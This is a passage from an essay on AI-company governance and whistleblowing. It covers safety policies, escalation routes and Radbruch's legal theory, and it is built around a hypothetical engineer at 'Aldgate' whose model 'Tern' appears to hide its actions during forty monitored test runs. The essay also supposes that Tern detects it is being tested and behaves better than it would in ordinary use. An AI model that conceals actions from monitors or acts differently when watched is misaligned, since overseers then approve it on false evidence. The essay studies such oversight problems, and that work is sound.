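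Many temporary departures from the rules are harmless. Anthropic's policy page (2026) has an October 2024 account of several times the company fell short of its own rules, including a round of tests it finished three days late. Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, and it lengthened the required interval from three months to six. That seems reasonable, and the company disclosed it voluntarily.

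An amendment can be harder to judge than an exception, because conduct that would have broken the old rule complies with the new one. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic's reason was that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by having an employee steal one. This may be right, but an employee checking whether the release followed the rules would need to compare both versions of the standard and should ask for the reasoning behind the change.

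### When a competitor has moved ahead

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

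Aldgate's chief executive would fail these conditions if he could point only to a rival's launch. At OpenAI, he would also have to comply with the Frontier Governance Framework, which the company published in May 2026 and designates as its framework under SB 53. This framework has no competitor clause, and in it OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Relaxing a safeguard under the Preparedness Framework, which does have a competitor clause, could therefore still break that promise, although the word "acceptable" gives the company wide discretion. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

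Other developers made similar allowances in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta assessed whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the same model could count as less dangerous after a competitor's release.

A good argument for such clauses is that keeping Tern off the market protects almost nobody if anyone can already download a model that gives criminals as much help. The argument against them is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose five developers each release a model that adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have added 2.5 points. A cap of one point on the total added risk would have stopped the third release.

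Which argument is stronger depends on the danger. A criminal needs only one helpful model, so a second may add little to the risk of misuse. But each model that escapes its developer's control is a separate source of accidents. Tern's concealment is a problem of control, so a rival's recklessness doesn't make Tern any safer, and Aldgate's engineer should say so if anyone cites the rival's launch to rebut her.

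### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a much firmer rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this rule with risk reports, public safety goals that it grades itself on, and a few commitments that depend on its competitors.

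Two of those commitments can require a delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. They don't cover a model below that threshold, even if it hides its actions.

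Anthropic reasoned that the danger to the public depends on all developers together. If it paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. People had thought Anthropic was binding itself more tightly than it was.

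He is right about the text, but a rule that managers can change still constrains them somewhat, because they have to change it openly and explain why. Under the old policy, an employee could argue that missing safeguards required a pause, whereas now she usually has to argue that a pause would be wise. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so she can ask for one but can't insist on it.

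The rewrite and its later amendments made some appeals easier. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees must receive the full report, and any of them could notice an omission like the forty runs. Until July, however, Anthropic promised the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, which was a larger group.

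### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face attack

In August 2026 OpenAI announced several changes to its safety practices and said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had concluded that its model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack capabilities.

The existing framework, from April 2025, requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August the update was still in progress, and OpenAI could no longer be sure of finishing it in time.

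In September, OpenAI recommended giving three people the power to veto a training run. This goes further than the old procedure, in which the advisory group cannot block anything. With three vetoes, a worried employee needs to convince only one of the three people. At a company with only an advisory group, she has to convince the group and then hope that the chief executive follows its advice.

### The order of escalation

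Aldgate's engineer should normally start with the people closest to the evidence and move up if they refuse or don't answer in time.

1. Her manager can explain the logs, correct the safety case or pause a test, perhaps on the same day. She should write down which runs worry her, where the logs are, what she wants done and by when. Since February 2026, Anthropic's staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might violate the policy, which suits someone who isn't sure yet.
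2. The safety body can reopen its assessment and order more tests. She should ask which version of the safety case it read and whether the forty runs were in it. OpenAI's employees may request a summary of test results and the advisory group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material.
3. An anonymous channel creates a record that managers can't easily ignore. SB 53 requires large developers to provide one for certain staff. Anthropic promises to investigate reports of non-compliance promptly, document its findings, protect those who report and update the board every quarter. She should keep the case number and the date.
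4. The board committee can demand information from managers. At OpenAI, the board can also reverse their decision. The committee needs a page or two that it can act on, with the decision she wants, the deadline and the names of those she has already told.
5. The controlling foundation or trust, where there is one, can put pressure on the board or replace its members. She should send it the same document, with the committee's answer attached.

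The last two steps are almost the same at OpenAI, because its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Anthropic's Trust is separate. According to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company designed the Trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic, and planned for it to elect a majority of the board within four years. The Trust can send a risk report to outside reviewers, but the policy does not ordinarily give it the power to stop a release.

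Anonymous channels have limits. Only two teams at Aldgate may open the training logs, so a report about forty particular runs would narrow its possible authors to a few people. The directors may not receive a quarterly update until after the launch. The channel may also cover less than an employee expects. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, notes that Anthropic's published reporting policy concerns suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. The reporting policy does appear to be open to research partners and outside evaluators as well as employees, though.

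The engineer should keep her evidence on Aldgate's own systems. Sending the logs to a private email account would give the company a separate reason to dismiss her and might expose information that attackers could use. She can keep a private note of dates, recipients and case numbers, usually without including any confidential detail. She should also record replies that count against her, including any innocent explanation of the runs, since anyone who later judges her will want to know whether she took that explanation seriously.

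### When to skip a step

She may bypass someone whose own conduct is the subject of the report, such as a manager who told someone to delete the forty runs from the safety case. Anthropic lets staff report to an executive outside the Responsible Scaling Officer's chain of command, and if the report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. Disagreeing with a manager isn't enough reason to bypass him. If he read about the runs and judged them harmless, he may be mistaken, but he is still the right person to ask why.

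Imminent harm can also justify skipping a step, depending on how long the step will probably take and how much time is left before the harm becomes hard to undo. If Aldgate plans to release Tern on Friday and the safety group meets the following Tuesday, she should write to the board committee now and copy the group. If the release is four weeks away, waiting two days for her manager does little harm and may clear up a misunderstanding.

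The remaining reason is that a warning might lead someone to destroy evidence. Companies routinely delete logs, so she can ask the legal department to preserve them without suspecting anyone of bad intentions. If she has specific grounds to fear that someone will delete them deliberately, she should ask before telling the people involved.

Each of these reasons justifies skipping only the step it applies to. A compromised manager is a reason to go to the safety group, but not to a journalist. Going straight to the committee still counts as escalation.

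### Two warnings at OpenAI

Employees can escalate a concern to the right people without changing anything. In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times) that two OpenAI employees had written to top executives months before the company's models attacked outside organisations. The employees worried that OpenAI was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the article. The reporters had seen the messages and wrote that the executives ignored them.

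The Straits Times republished the article with an AI-generated summary above it. According to the summary, the executives disregarded the warnings to meet release deadlines, and OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

The emails are good evidence that the executives were warned. They are weaker evidence about motive, and they can't prove that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Still, the warnings were about the same kind of weakness that OpenAI spent the following months trying to fix.

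It also matters who receives the warning. Under OpenAI's framework, the leadership makes the final decision and also answers for the schedule, so an employee who warns only executives is asking them to overrule themselves. An employee who gets no reply within a few days should treat that as a refusal and write to the board's committee. Aldgate's engineer can make this easier by stating in her first message when she will escalate, because this sounds less like a threat if she says it before anyone has turned her down.

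Some employees conclude that the process is too slow. David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and criticised its safety culture in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but the pace inside the company made that next to impossible. He was objecting to OpenAI's general approach to safety, and a committee can much more easily grant an appeal about forty runs and one release date.

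### The board that removed Sam Altman

On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the board's greatest power by dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. On paper they were in a very strong position, because they sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no seat.

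Their decision lasted five days. The directors gave almost no further explanation. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. The crisis had also put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many of them stood to gain from it. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the four directors, signed the letter too. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

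The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. It would therefore be wrong to describe his removal as a safety decision that investors reversed. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

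Preparation matters for anyone planning an appeal. Sutskever testified in 2025, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, that he had sent the independent directors a long memo about Altman's conduct. He did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions disappear, which is a standard reason to bypass a recipient who is implicated in the complaint. But he also testified that much of his material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked important parts of it with the people involved. When employees demanded an explanation, the board had no independent findings to show them.

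A board's formal power therefore depends on whether staff and investors keep working with it after the decision. Anthropic's Trust has a similar problem, since the company's 2023 announcement described a fail-safe that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Delaying one model is far easier for staff and investors to accept than removing a popular chief executive, so a board is more likely to be able to keep a delay in place, particularly if it can explain the evidence.

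The engineer asks Aldgate's committee for a delay until someone outside the launch team has examined the forty runs. Two days later the chair replies that the chief executive has assured the directors that staff investigated every monitoring failure. The engineer searches the records and finds no such investigation.

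## The threshold tests: gross injustice and systematic deception

Aldgate's chief executive may have made up the investigation that the engineer failed to find, or he may have repeated what a subordinate told him. It's also possible that the records are in a folder she can't open. The engineer needs to know which of these is true, and whether any of them would free her from treating Tern's approval as binding.

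Lawyers have long argued about what to do when a valid statute requires something monstrous. The best-known answer comes from Germany just after the Second World War, and the gross injustice and systematic deception tests adapt it to companies. Nazi statutes were a much graver problem than a software release, but the comparison helps because judges and philosophers have spent eighty years debating how high to set such a threshold and who may apply it.

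### Radbruch's formula

In *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946), Gustav Radbruch, a law professor whom the Nazis had dismissed in 1933, discussed several criminal cases then before German courts. In one, a justice department clerk named Puttfarken had informed on a merchant named Göttig for writing on a lavatory wall that Hitler was a mass murderer and to blame for the war. A court sentenced Göttig to death, and the regime executed him. After the war, a court in Thuringia sentenced Puttfarken to life imprisonment as an accomplice to murder. This implied that the judges who condemned Göttig were murderers, although they had followed the legal forms of the time.

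Radbruch thought law serves justice, legal certainty and the public benefit, and he ranked public benefit last. Any statute creates some certainty, because people can find out what it requires and expect officials to apply it consistently. He considered this certainty a part of justice. A properly enacted statute therefore normally prevails even when it is unjust and does not benefit the public.

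Radbruch made two exceptions. The first, now often called the *intolerability formula*, is that a statute must yield to justice when the conflict between them becomes intolerable. He admitted that he could not draw this line more sharply. The second, the *disavowal formula*, is that a statute lacks the nature of law if its makers did not even attempt justice and deliberately betrayed equality, which he regarded as the core of justice. He thought this line was perfectly clear, and that statutes treating some human beings as subhuman crossed it.

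Philosophers disagree about whether these are two formulas. David Dyzenhaus sees a single scale running from minor conflicts to major ones. Lars Vinx, writing in the *Revista da Faculdade de Direito da Universidade de Lisboa* (Lisbon Law Review, 2025), argues from Radbruch's earlier books that the two parts are distinct. Keeping them apart is useful for a company because well-meaning people can produce an intolerable result, and intolerability concerns what a rule does to people, while disavowal concerns what its makers intended.

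Radbruch warned that his own idea posed "frightful dangers" to legal certainty, and he wanted only a higher court or the legislature to invalidate statutes, rather than individual judges. He also wrote that an executioner has no duty to check whether the sentence he carries out is lawful.

### The killings at the Berlin Wall

German courts later applied the formula to deaths at the East German border. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), about two and a half million people fled East Germany between 1949 and 1961. The government then built the Wall and lined the border with mines and automatic guns. Prosecutors counted 264 deaths, and one private group counted 938.

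The written law let guards shoot to stop a serious crime, but it described this as the most extreme use of force and required them to preserve life where possible. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court acknowledged that the wording matched West Germany's own rules. But the guards' orders were to arrest or "annihilate" anyone crossing and to protect the border at all costs. In December 1984, two guards shot Michael-Horst Schmidt, aged 20, in the back as he climbed the Wall with a ladder. Nobody gave him first aid, and he bled to death before he reached a hospital two hours later. The guards' superiors congratulated them and regretted only how much ammunition they had used.

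After reunification, German courts convicted three senior East German leaders, Fritz Streletz, Heinz Kessler and Egon Krenz, of intentional homicide and sentenced them to prison terms of five and a half to seven and a half years. The defendants argued that East German law had permitted the shootings and that nobody could withdraw that permission afterwards.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected Streletz and Kessler's argument in 1996. Citing Radbruch, it accepted that a merely unjust statute can remain valid because it still creates order, and that judges should disregard enacted law only in absolutely exceptional cases. It found this case exceptional because the practice put a ban on crossing the border above the lives of unarmed people who threatened nobody. The Federal Court of Justice, the highest criminal court, had found Radbruch's criteria too imprecise to use alone and had supplemented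 them with international human rights treaties, including one that East Germany ratified in 1974.

The three men then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that Germany had punished them for acts that were not crimes at the time, and they lost. The court declined to choose between the German courts' lines of reasoning and relied heavily on East Germany's own constitution and statutes. The leaders had published one set of rules and then overrode them with secret orders. Because they had created an "appearance of legality", they could not defend themselves with a practice they had imposed that defied their own published law.

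*Rejecting Radbruch* (2004) interprets this judgment as a clear rejection of the formula. That reading seems a little strong, since the judges expressly left the German reasoning alone. But they showed that a court can reach the same result without Radbruch by holding powerful people to their own announced standards. On the same day, in *K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights also found no violation in the case of a former border guard, so it did not limit responsibility to the people at the top. The guard could rely only on orders that contradicted the published law, a much weaker justification than the court's sentence that Radbruch's executioner had.

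### What his critics and defenders argued about

The English philosopher Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, objected to the claim that a wicked statute is not law. He discussed a woman who reported her husband in 1944 for insulting Hitler because she wanted to be rid of him. On Hart's account, a German court convicted her in 1949 by declaring the Nazi statute void. (H. O. Pappe showed in 1960 that this account misdescribed the court's reasoning, and Hart later treated the case as hypothetical, but his argument does not depend on the account being accurate.) Hart would have preferred parliament to pass an openly retroactive law, or the court to let her go. Either course would have made clear what was being sacrificed, whereas saying the statute was never law hid the court's sacrifice of the principle against retroactive punishment.

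Hart also thought that Radbruch cared too much about validity, because calling a rule valid does not settle whether anyone should obey it. In his view, we can simply say that some laws are "law but too evil to be obeyed", which everyone understands.

This is good advice for employees. If the engineer tells Aldgate's directors that their approval is void, she starts an argument about corporate procedure that the company's lawyers will probably win. If she instead tells them, "You approved this properly, but I won't help because I think it will kill people", they have to discuss the danger to those people.

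The American legal theorist Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that Hart had considered only what Nazi law was for and ignored how badly it functioned as law. Fuller imagined a selfish king who issues commands but never checks who obeyed them, so he regularly punishes loyal subjects and rewards disobedient ones. When the king starts checking, he grows careless about his wording, and nobody can tell what he wants. He can't create a legal system this way, even for his own selfish purposes. The king fails to meet the minimum standards that Fuller called the internal morality of law.

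The Nazis constantly violated Fuller's requirements for law. After they shot more than seventy of their own members in the Röhm purge of 1934, Hitler had his cabinet legalise the killings retroactively. Rumours of secret statutes circulated throughout the regime. Courts ignored even Nazi statutes when they were inconvenient. One of the laws used against the soldier in Hart's example covered only public remarks, but he had spoken privately to his wife. Fuller believed that post-war judges could have refused to recognise such statutes on these grounds alone, without appealing to any higher moral law.

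His approach is the easiest to use inside a company, because people who disagree deeply about AI risk can still agree on whether the safety group saw the document it was supposed to see.

Radbruch has modern defenders too. Robert Alexy (2013) argues that law necessarily claims to be correct, so it has an ideal side as well as an authoritative one, and extreme injustice is not law. Finnis (2014), in *Law as Fact and as Reason for Action*, notes that on Alexy's view most unjust laws still count as law. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, suggests that Alexy and Radbruch may have described how judges ought to decide cases rather than what law is. The engineer can leave that question open, because she only needs to know what to do.

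She can still use an argument from another of Alexy's works. He imagines a constitution that declares its country an unjust republic, and points out that this declaration defeats itself. An approval that read "we find Tern safe to release, on evidence we know to be false" would defeat itself in a similar way, because signing a safety approval implies a claim to have judged the evidence.

### What carries over to a company

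All these writers were discussing states, so applying their ideas to an AI developer is an argument by analogy. No court would cancel Tern's release just because it might fail Radbruch's test.

The presumption in favour of the rule carries over well, because approval rules also create a kind of certainty. Once the right people have made a decision, the launch team, the auditor and the customers can all rely on it. If every employee obeyed only the approvals she agreed with, approvals would have no force. So a wrong approval normally still binds, and exceptions have to be rare. Radbruch's caution about who may invalidate a statute also applies here. An engineer who finds that an approval has lost its authority does not gain the chief executive's powers.

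The comparison is weaker elsewhere, because company rules have less moral authority than law and because Aldgate answers to courts and regulators. The first difference is a reason to set the bar lower than Radbruch did, and the second is a reason to keep it high. The two matter most in different cases. A modest response, such as declining to work on a project, needs less justification than disabling the launch.

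Fuller's requirement that rules be public also needs adjusting. Aldgate can have good reasons not to publish its security procedures, and a rule known to everyone it binds is hardly a secret law. An internal instruction that contradicts the published safety framework is more worrying, because Aldgate then gets credit for the published rule while following a more convenient one, as East Germany's leaders did. Retroactive approval is another warning sign. If the chief executive releases Tern early and the committee backdates its consent, nobody has exercised the judgement that the rule was supposed to ensure.

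Uncertainty makes the biggest difference. An order to shoot a man on a ladder has a fairly predictable result, but a model release usually creates only a chance of harm, and informed people disagree about how large that chance is. The German judges wanted more specific criteria for an intolerable statute, and employees need such criteria even more.

### The gross injustice test

An approval fails the gross injustice test when carrying it out would cause harm so grave that no legitimate purpose of the approval could justify it. Four signs help identify such harm.

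| Sign | Suggests gross injustice | Suggests an ordinary bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Death, lasting injury or loss of liberty | Inconvenience, or losses that money can repair |
| Number harmed | Many people, or a few who are almost certain to suffer | A small chance of harm to a few |
| Irreversibility | Aldgate has published the model's weights, or the harm occurs before anyone can notice it | Aldgate can withdraw the model within hours |
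| Lack of consent | Patients and bystanders who don't know about the risk | Informed testers who can stop at any time |

An injustice must be severe to count as gross. A release that gives ten million customers slightly worse answers is not a gross injustice, because a minor harm does not become one by affecting many people. The other signs help determine how severe the injustice must be.

The harm must also be worse than what would happen without the release. A medical model that makes some fatal mistakes may still prevent more deaths than it causes. Someone who counts only the deaths it causes will mistake an imperfect product for a gross injustice.

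Probability is the hardest part to judge. Suppose the engineer puts the chance that Tern causes a fatal accident at one in twenty, while the safety group puts it at one in a thousand. If she may use her own number, any sufficiently frightened employee can pass the test. She should therefore first check whether the harm is intolerable even on the approvers' estimate. If it is, she doesn't have to be better than they are at predicting accidents. The European Court of Human Rights did something similar when it judged East Germany's leaders by the country's own laws. If the approvers never made an estimate, or made an absurd one, she needs evidence strong enough to persuade a competent outsider with no stake in the launch.

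That rule has an awkward consequence. An executive might sincerely believe that building ever more capable models carries a one in ten chance of killing most of humanity, yet keep approving them because he thinks his competitors are less careful. By his own estimate, his whole enterprise looks grossly unjust to the billions of people who never agreed to it. Some employees at AI companies might accept that conclusion. It is a serious argument for resigning, or for asking governments to stop all developers at once, and his argument about competitors doesn't fully answer it. But it is a weak reason to override one particular approval, unless that release accounts for a substantial part of the danger. Someone who objects to every model on these grounds is objecting to the industry, and would object to Tern just as much if the forty runs had never happened.

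Radbruch's concern with equality also has a counterpart here. Suppose Aldgate decides that Tern is too unreliable for hospitals in California, then sells the same version to hospitals in a country where patients can't sue. The approvers can't claim that they weighed everyone's safety and made an honest mistake, because they recognized the danger and chose to expose patients who couldn't sue.

### The systematic deception test

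The systematic deception test applies when people obtained an approval by repeatedly and deliberately misleading those who gave it. Similarly, in contract law, a person can usually undo an agreement that the other side obtained by fraud.

The deception test is further from Radbruch, who was not writing about deceived legislators. The closest argument in his essay is one he quotes from a prosecutor in Saxony, who considered Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933 invalid because the Nazis had arrested the Communist deputies and threatened others before the vote. The prosecutor was objecting to coercion, but deception raises a similar objection, that the lawmakers' consent was less valid than it appeared.

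*Materiality* comes first, because safety cases always leave things out. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact need not be certain to change the result. This standard works well for approvals if a competent member of the safety group takes the shareholder's place. The forty runs are clearly material, because they bear on the condition under which Aldgate's own approval lapses.

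*Repetition* needs justifying as a requirement, because one lie can be enough to undo a contract. A single deliberate lie about the forty runs would also be a good reason to reopen Tern's approval. But letting an employee stop treating the approval as binding should require more than that, because approval procedures have to survive some dishonesty and many mistakes. If someone leaves out a result, the employee points it out and the group corrects the record, the procedure has worked. If someone misleads the group again after her warning, there is much less reason to expect the group to correct itself. Copies of the same false sentence in three documents should count as one deception, because one careless person may have pasted it into all three.

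*Intent* is hard to see directly, but it often leaves evidence. The strongest is a false answer to a direct question, given by someone who had the true answer in his inbox. Other evidence includes a later draft that omits runs an earlier one contained, or different versions of the results for engineers and directors. A missed deadline, a confusing spreadsheet or a written note calling the test faulty suggests an innocent explanation. Courts treat a person who deliberately avoids learning an obvious truth much as they treat one who knows it, and the engineer can reasonably do the same with an executive who refuses to open her memo because he suspects what it contains.

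She also has to establish *who was misled*. Deception undermines the approval only if it misled the people responsible for giving, advising on or overseeing that approval. Helen Toner alleged this kind of deception when she complained about what Sam Altman told OpenAI's board. California, by contrast, alleges that OpenAI assured the public of precautions it did not take. Lying to customers may break the law and do great harm, but if the approvers knew the truth, they still made an informed decision.

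The model might also be the one that deceives. Suppose Tern detected that it was being tested and behaved better than it would in ordinary use, so the safety group approved it on false evidence. The group was wrong about something material, perhaps many times, but no person lied to it. The engineer should tell the group at once, and the group should withdraw its approval, but she has no reason to distrust its members. The systematic deception test concerns people who corrupt the procedure, because telling someone is usually enough to fix a mistake.

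### Outweighing an approval and undermining it

Gross injustice outweighs an approval even if the approval is valid, while systematic deception undermines the approval itself, whether or not the model is dangerous. The difference shows if we suppose that every approver learns everything the engineer knows. That would resolve a deception problem, because the approvers could make a fresh decision, but an injustice would remain, and their approval would be harder to defend because they could no longer claim ignorance.

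The deception test therefore justifies only returning the decision to the authorised people. If the safety group studies the forty runs and approves Tern again, the engineer can't keep citing the lie someone told in August. Proving the deception also doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since a deceived committee may have approved a harmless one.

Two well-known theories of whistleblowing differ in a similar way. In the early 1980s the philosopher Richard De George argued that an employee may go public if the company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm, she has reported the problem to her superior, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that disclosure will bring the necessary change. His focus on serious harm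 is close to the gross injustice test. But permitting disclosure without convincing documents seems too generous to the accuser when the evidence consists of ambiguous logs and the accusation could wreck innocent colleagues' careers.

Michael Davis pointed out in 1996 that this kind of theory fits some famous whistleblowers badly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, argued against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* the night before it broke apart in January 1986. By the time he testified to the presidential commission, the seven astronauts were dead, so his testimony could not save them. Davis proposed that the duty to speak comes from complicity. In his view, an employee must reveal what she learned through her work if the organisation is committing a serious moral wrong and her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. The duty applies only if her beliefs about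 this are justified and true.

Davis explains better why deception matters even before anyone suffers. If Aldgate's safety case relies on the engineer's monitoring summary and someone has removed the forty runs from it, her work is helping to mislead the directors. That gives her a personal reason to correct it that a colleague in the sales department lacks. De George's theory applies more easily than Davis's to that colleague, who may have learned of a lethal defect by accident without contributing to it. Davis's requirement that the beliefs be true is also of little use in August, when a careful person can check her reasons but not yet the outcome.

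Neither theory gives much guidance on what else an employee may do once she has passed the threshold. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 sets such limits for its own models. If Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but it should still not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist shutdown. Claude is held to these limits because people can't yet verify whether an AI model's judgement deserves trust. That reason is specific to AI, so it doesn't settle what a human employee may do. But the constitution is a clear example of a rule that permits refusal in response to extreme misconduct and still forbids sabotage.

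### Three versions of Tern's release

Suppose first that the safety group had known about the forty runs all along. Four of its seven members conclude that a fault in the test software delayed the logs, so Tern only appeared to hide its actions. The other three disagree and record their reasons. The chief executive sides with the majority. The engineer has examined the logs more closely than anyone and is convinced the majority is wrong.

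She may be right, but neither test is met. Nobody misled the approvers, and on their own assessment the release isn't grossly unjust. They considered her evidence, as Aldgate appointed them to do, and judged it differently. She can ask them to publish the dissent, or to repeat the runs with the software repaired, which might settle the matter within a week. Most disputes over AI safety are probably like this one, and if an employee calls them all deception, nobody will listen when she finds a real case.

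In another version, the launch manager receives her memo about the runs in August and leaves them out of the safety case. The safety group asks him in writing for every monitoring failure, and he replies that the list is complete. She sends the memo again. In September the chief executive asks him what to tell the board committee, and he answers that staff have investigated everything. The chief executive passes this on in good faith.

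This meets the systematic deception test. The manager had the memo on both occasions, he answered two direct questions falsely, and his answers concerned the condition on which Aldgate's approval depended. The approval should no longer bind anyone until the safety group and the chief executive have reconsidered it. Getting them to do so may be easy, since neither has done anything wrong. She can send both of them the memo, the dates and the manager's replies.

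Her position is harder if the chief executive knew the truth about the runs, because the person who approves the release was then not deceived. But Aldgate's rules require him to decide on the advice of a safety group and under the oversight of a committee, and he has knowingly let both work from false information. He can't rely on a procedure that he helped to corrupt, any more than East Germany's leaders could rely on theirs. She should take the evidence to the committee, which is the only body in the chain that is still honest and has power over him. If the directors read it and still allow the release, they are no longer deceived, and she has to ask whether the release itself is grossly unjust.

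The engineer actually knows less than this. She has found an omission and an assurance that appears to be false, but nothing yet connects either to someone who knew the truth. Before she accuses anyone, she should ask the chair which document the chief executive relied on. If the chair produces a report she has never seen, her suspicion may prove unfounded. If he names the launch manager, she knows whose emails are relevant.

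The last version involves no secrets. Aldgate plans to license Tern to a hospital chain, where it will advise nurses on which emergency patients to send home. A careful pilot shows that nurses using Tern send home by mistake 12 more critically ill people per 10,000 patients than nurses working alone, even after counting the patients Tern helps. The chain sees 50,000 emergency patients a month, so there will be 60 more of these errors each month, and about one in five of the patients affected will die. Everyone who must sign the contract reads these figures and approves it anyway, because it is worth a great deal of money and the chain wants to employ fewer nurses.

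Here the approval is valid and informed, and the release will kill about twelve people a month. Medical regulators or the courts may well forbid such a use, in which case the engineer doesn't need a moral test. SB 53 probably won't help, because its definition of catastrophic risk concerns single incidents and these patients would die separately. If no authority has yet stopped the release, it meets every part of the gross injustice test on Aldgate's own numbers. The patients did not accept the risk, even if the company can point to the hospital chain's written acceptance. Most patients will never learn that Tern had any part in sending them home.

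## When an employee may refuse, report or disclose

The chair of Aldgate's committee replies that the chief executive relied on the launch manager, who had assured him in writing that staff investigated every monitoring failure. A colleague then shows the engineer an August email in which the manager told an assistant to leave the forty runs out of the safety case. The engineer sends both documents to the committee and the safety group. A week later, neither has answered, and Aldgate still plans to release Tern in ten days.

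The approval now appears to fail the systematic deception test, because the launch manager misled first the safety group and then the chief executive. The engineer still has to choose among refusing to work on the release, resigning, reporting to an authority, consulting an outside expert and going public. The last three need stronger reasons, mainly because they disclose Aldgate's information to people who have no duty to the company.

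### Refusing to take part

Refusal needs the least justification because it leaves the decision with Aldgate. The engineer needs an honest, considered belief that her own work would contribute to serious harm or to a deception, but she doesn't have to prove that Tern is dangerous. She should state exactly what she won't do, such as signing the monitoring summary while it omits the forty runs, and offer to carry on with the rest of her job. If nobody else can run the final checks, her refusal would stop the release, so she needs evidence good enough to justify stopping it openly.

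Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, forbids employers to punish an employee for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a statute or regulation. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeal court held that the employee must show that the activity really would have been illegal. An employee who reports the same activity needs only reasonable cause to believe that it was illegal. Refusing can therefore be legally riskier than reporting, even though it is the milder act. An employee who refuses is usually safer if she also describes the suspected violation in writing to someone with authority over her, since the law treats that as a report.

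If what she refuses to do would break no law, Aldgate can generally dismiss her for refusing. It might also dismiss her later and give another reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but a court would need more evidence to find that OpenAI fired her for objecting.

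### Resigning

An employee should consider resigning when staying would mean contributing to something seriously wrong and nobody inside seems willing to stop it. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems far more capable than people, left in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that his disagreement with the company's leaders about its core priorities had reached a breaking point, and that he accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". He could make that criticism without revealing technical secrets because it concerned the company's priorities.

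Resignations sometimes get attention that internal memos don't. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack. His public warning about human extinction spread widely, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed slowing the most advanced research. Coxon was not solely responsible, because staff at several developers had signed a letter over the summer calling for a slowdown.

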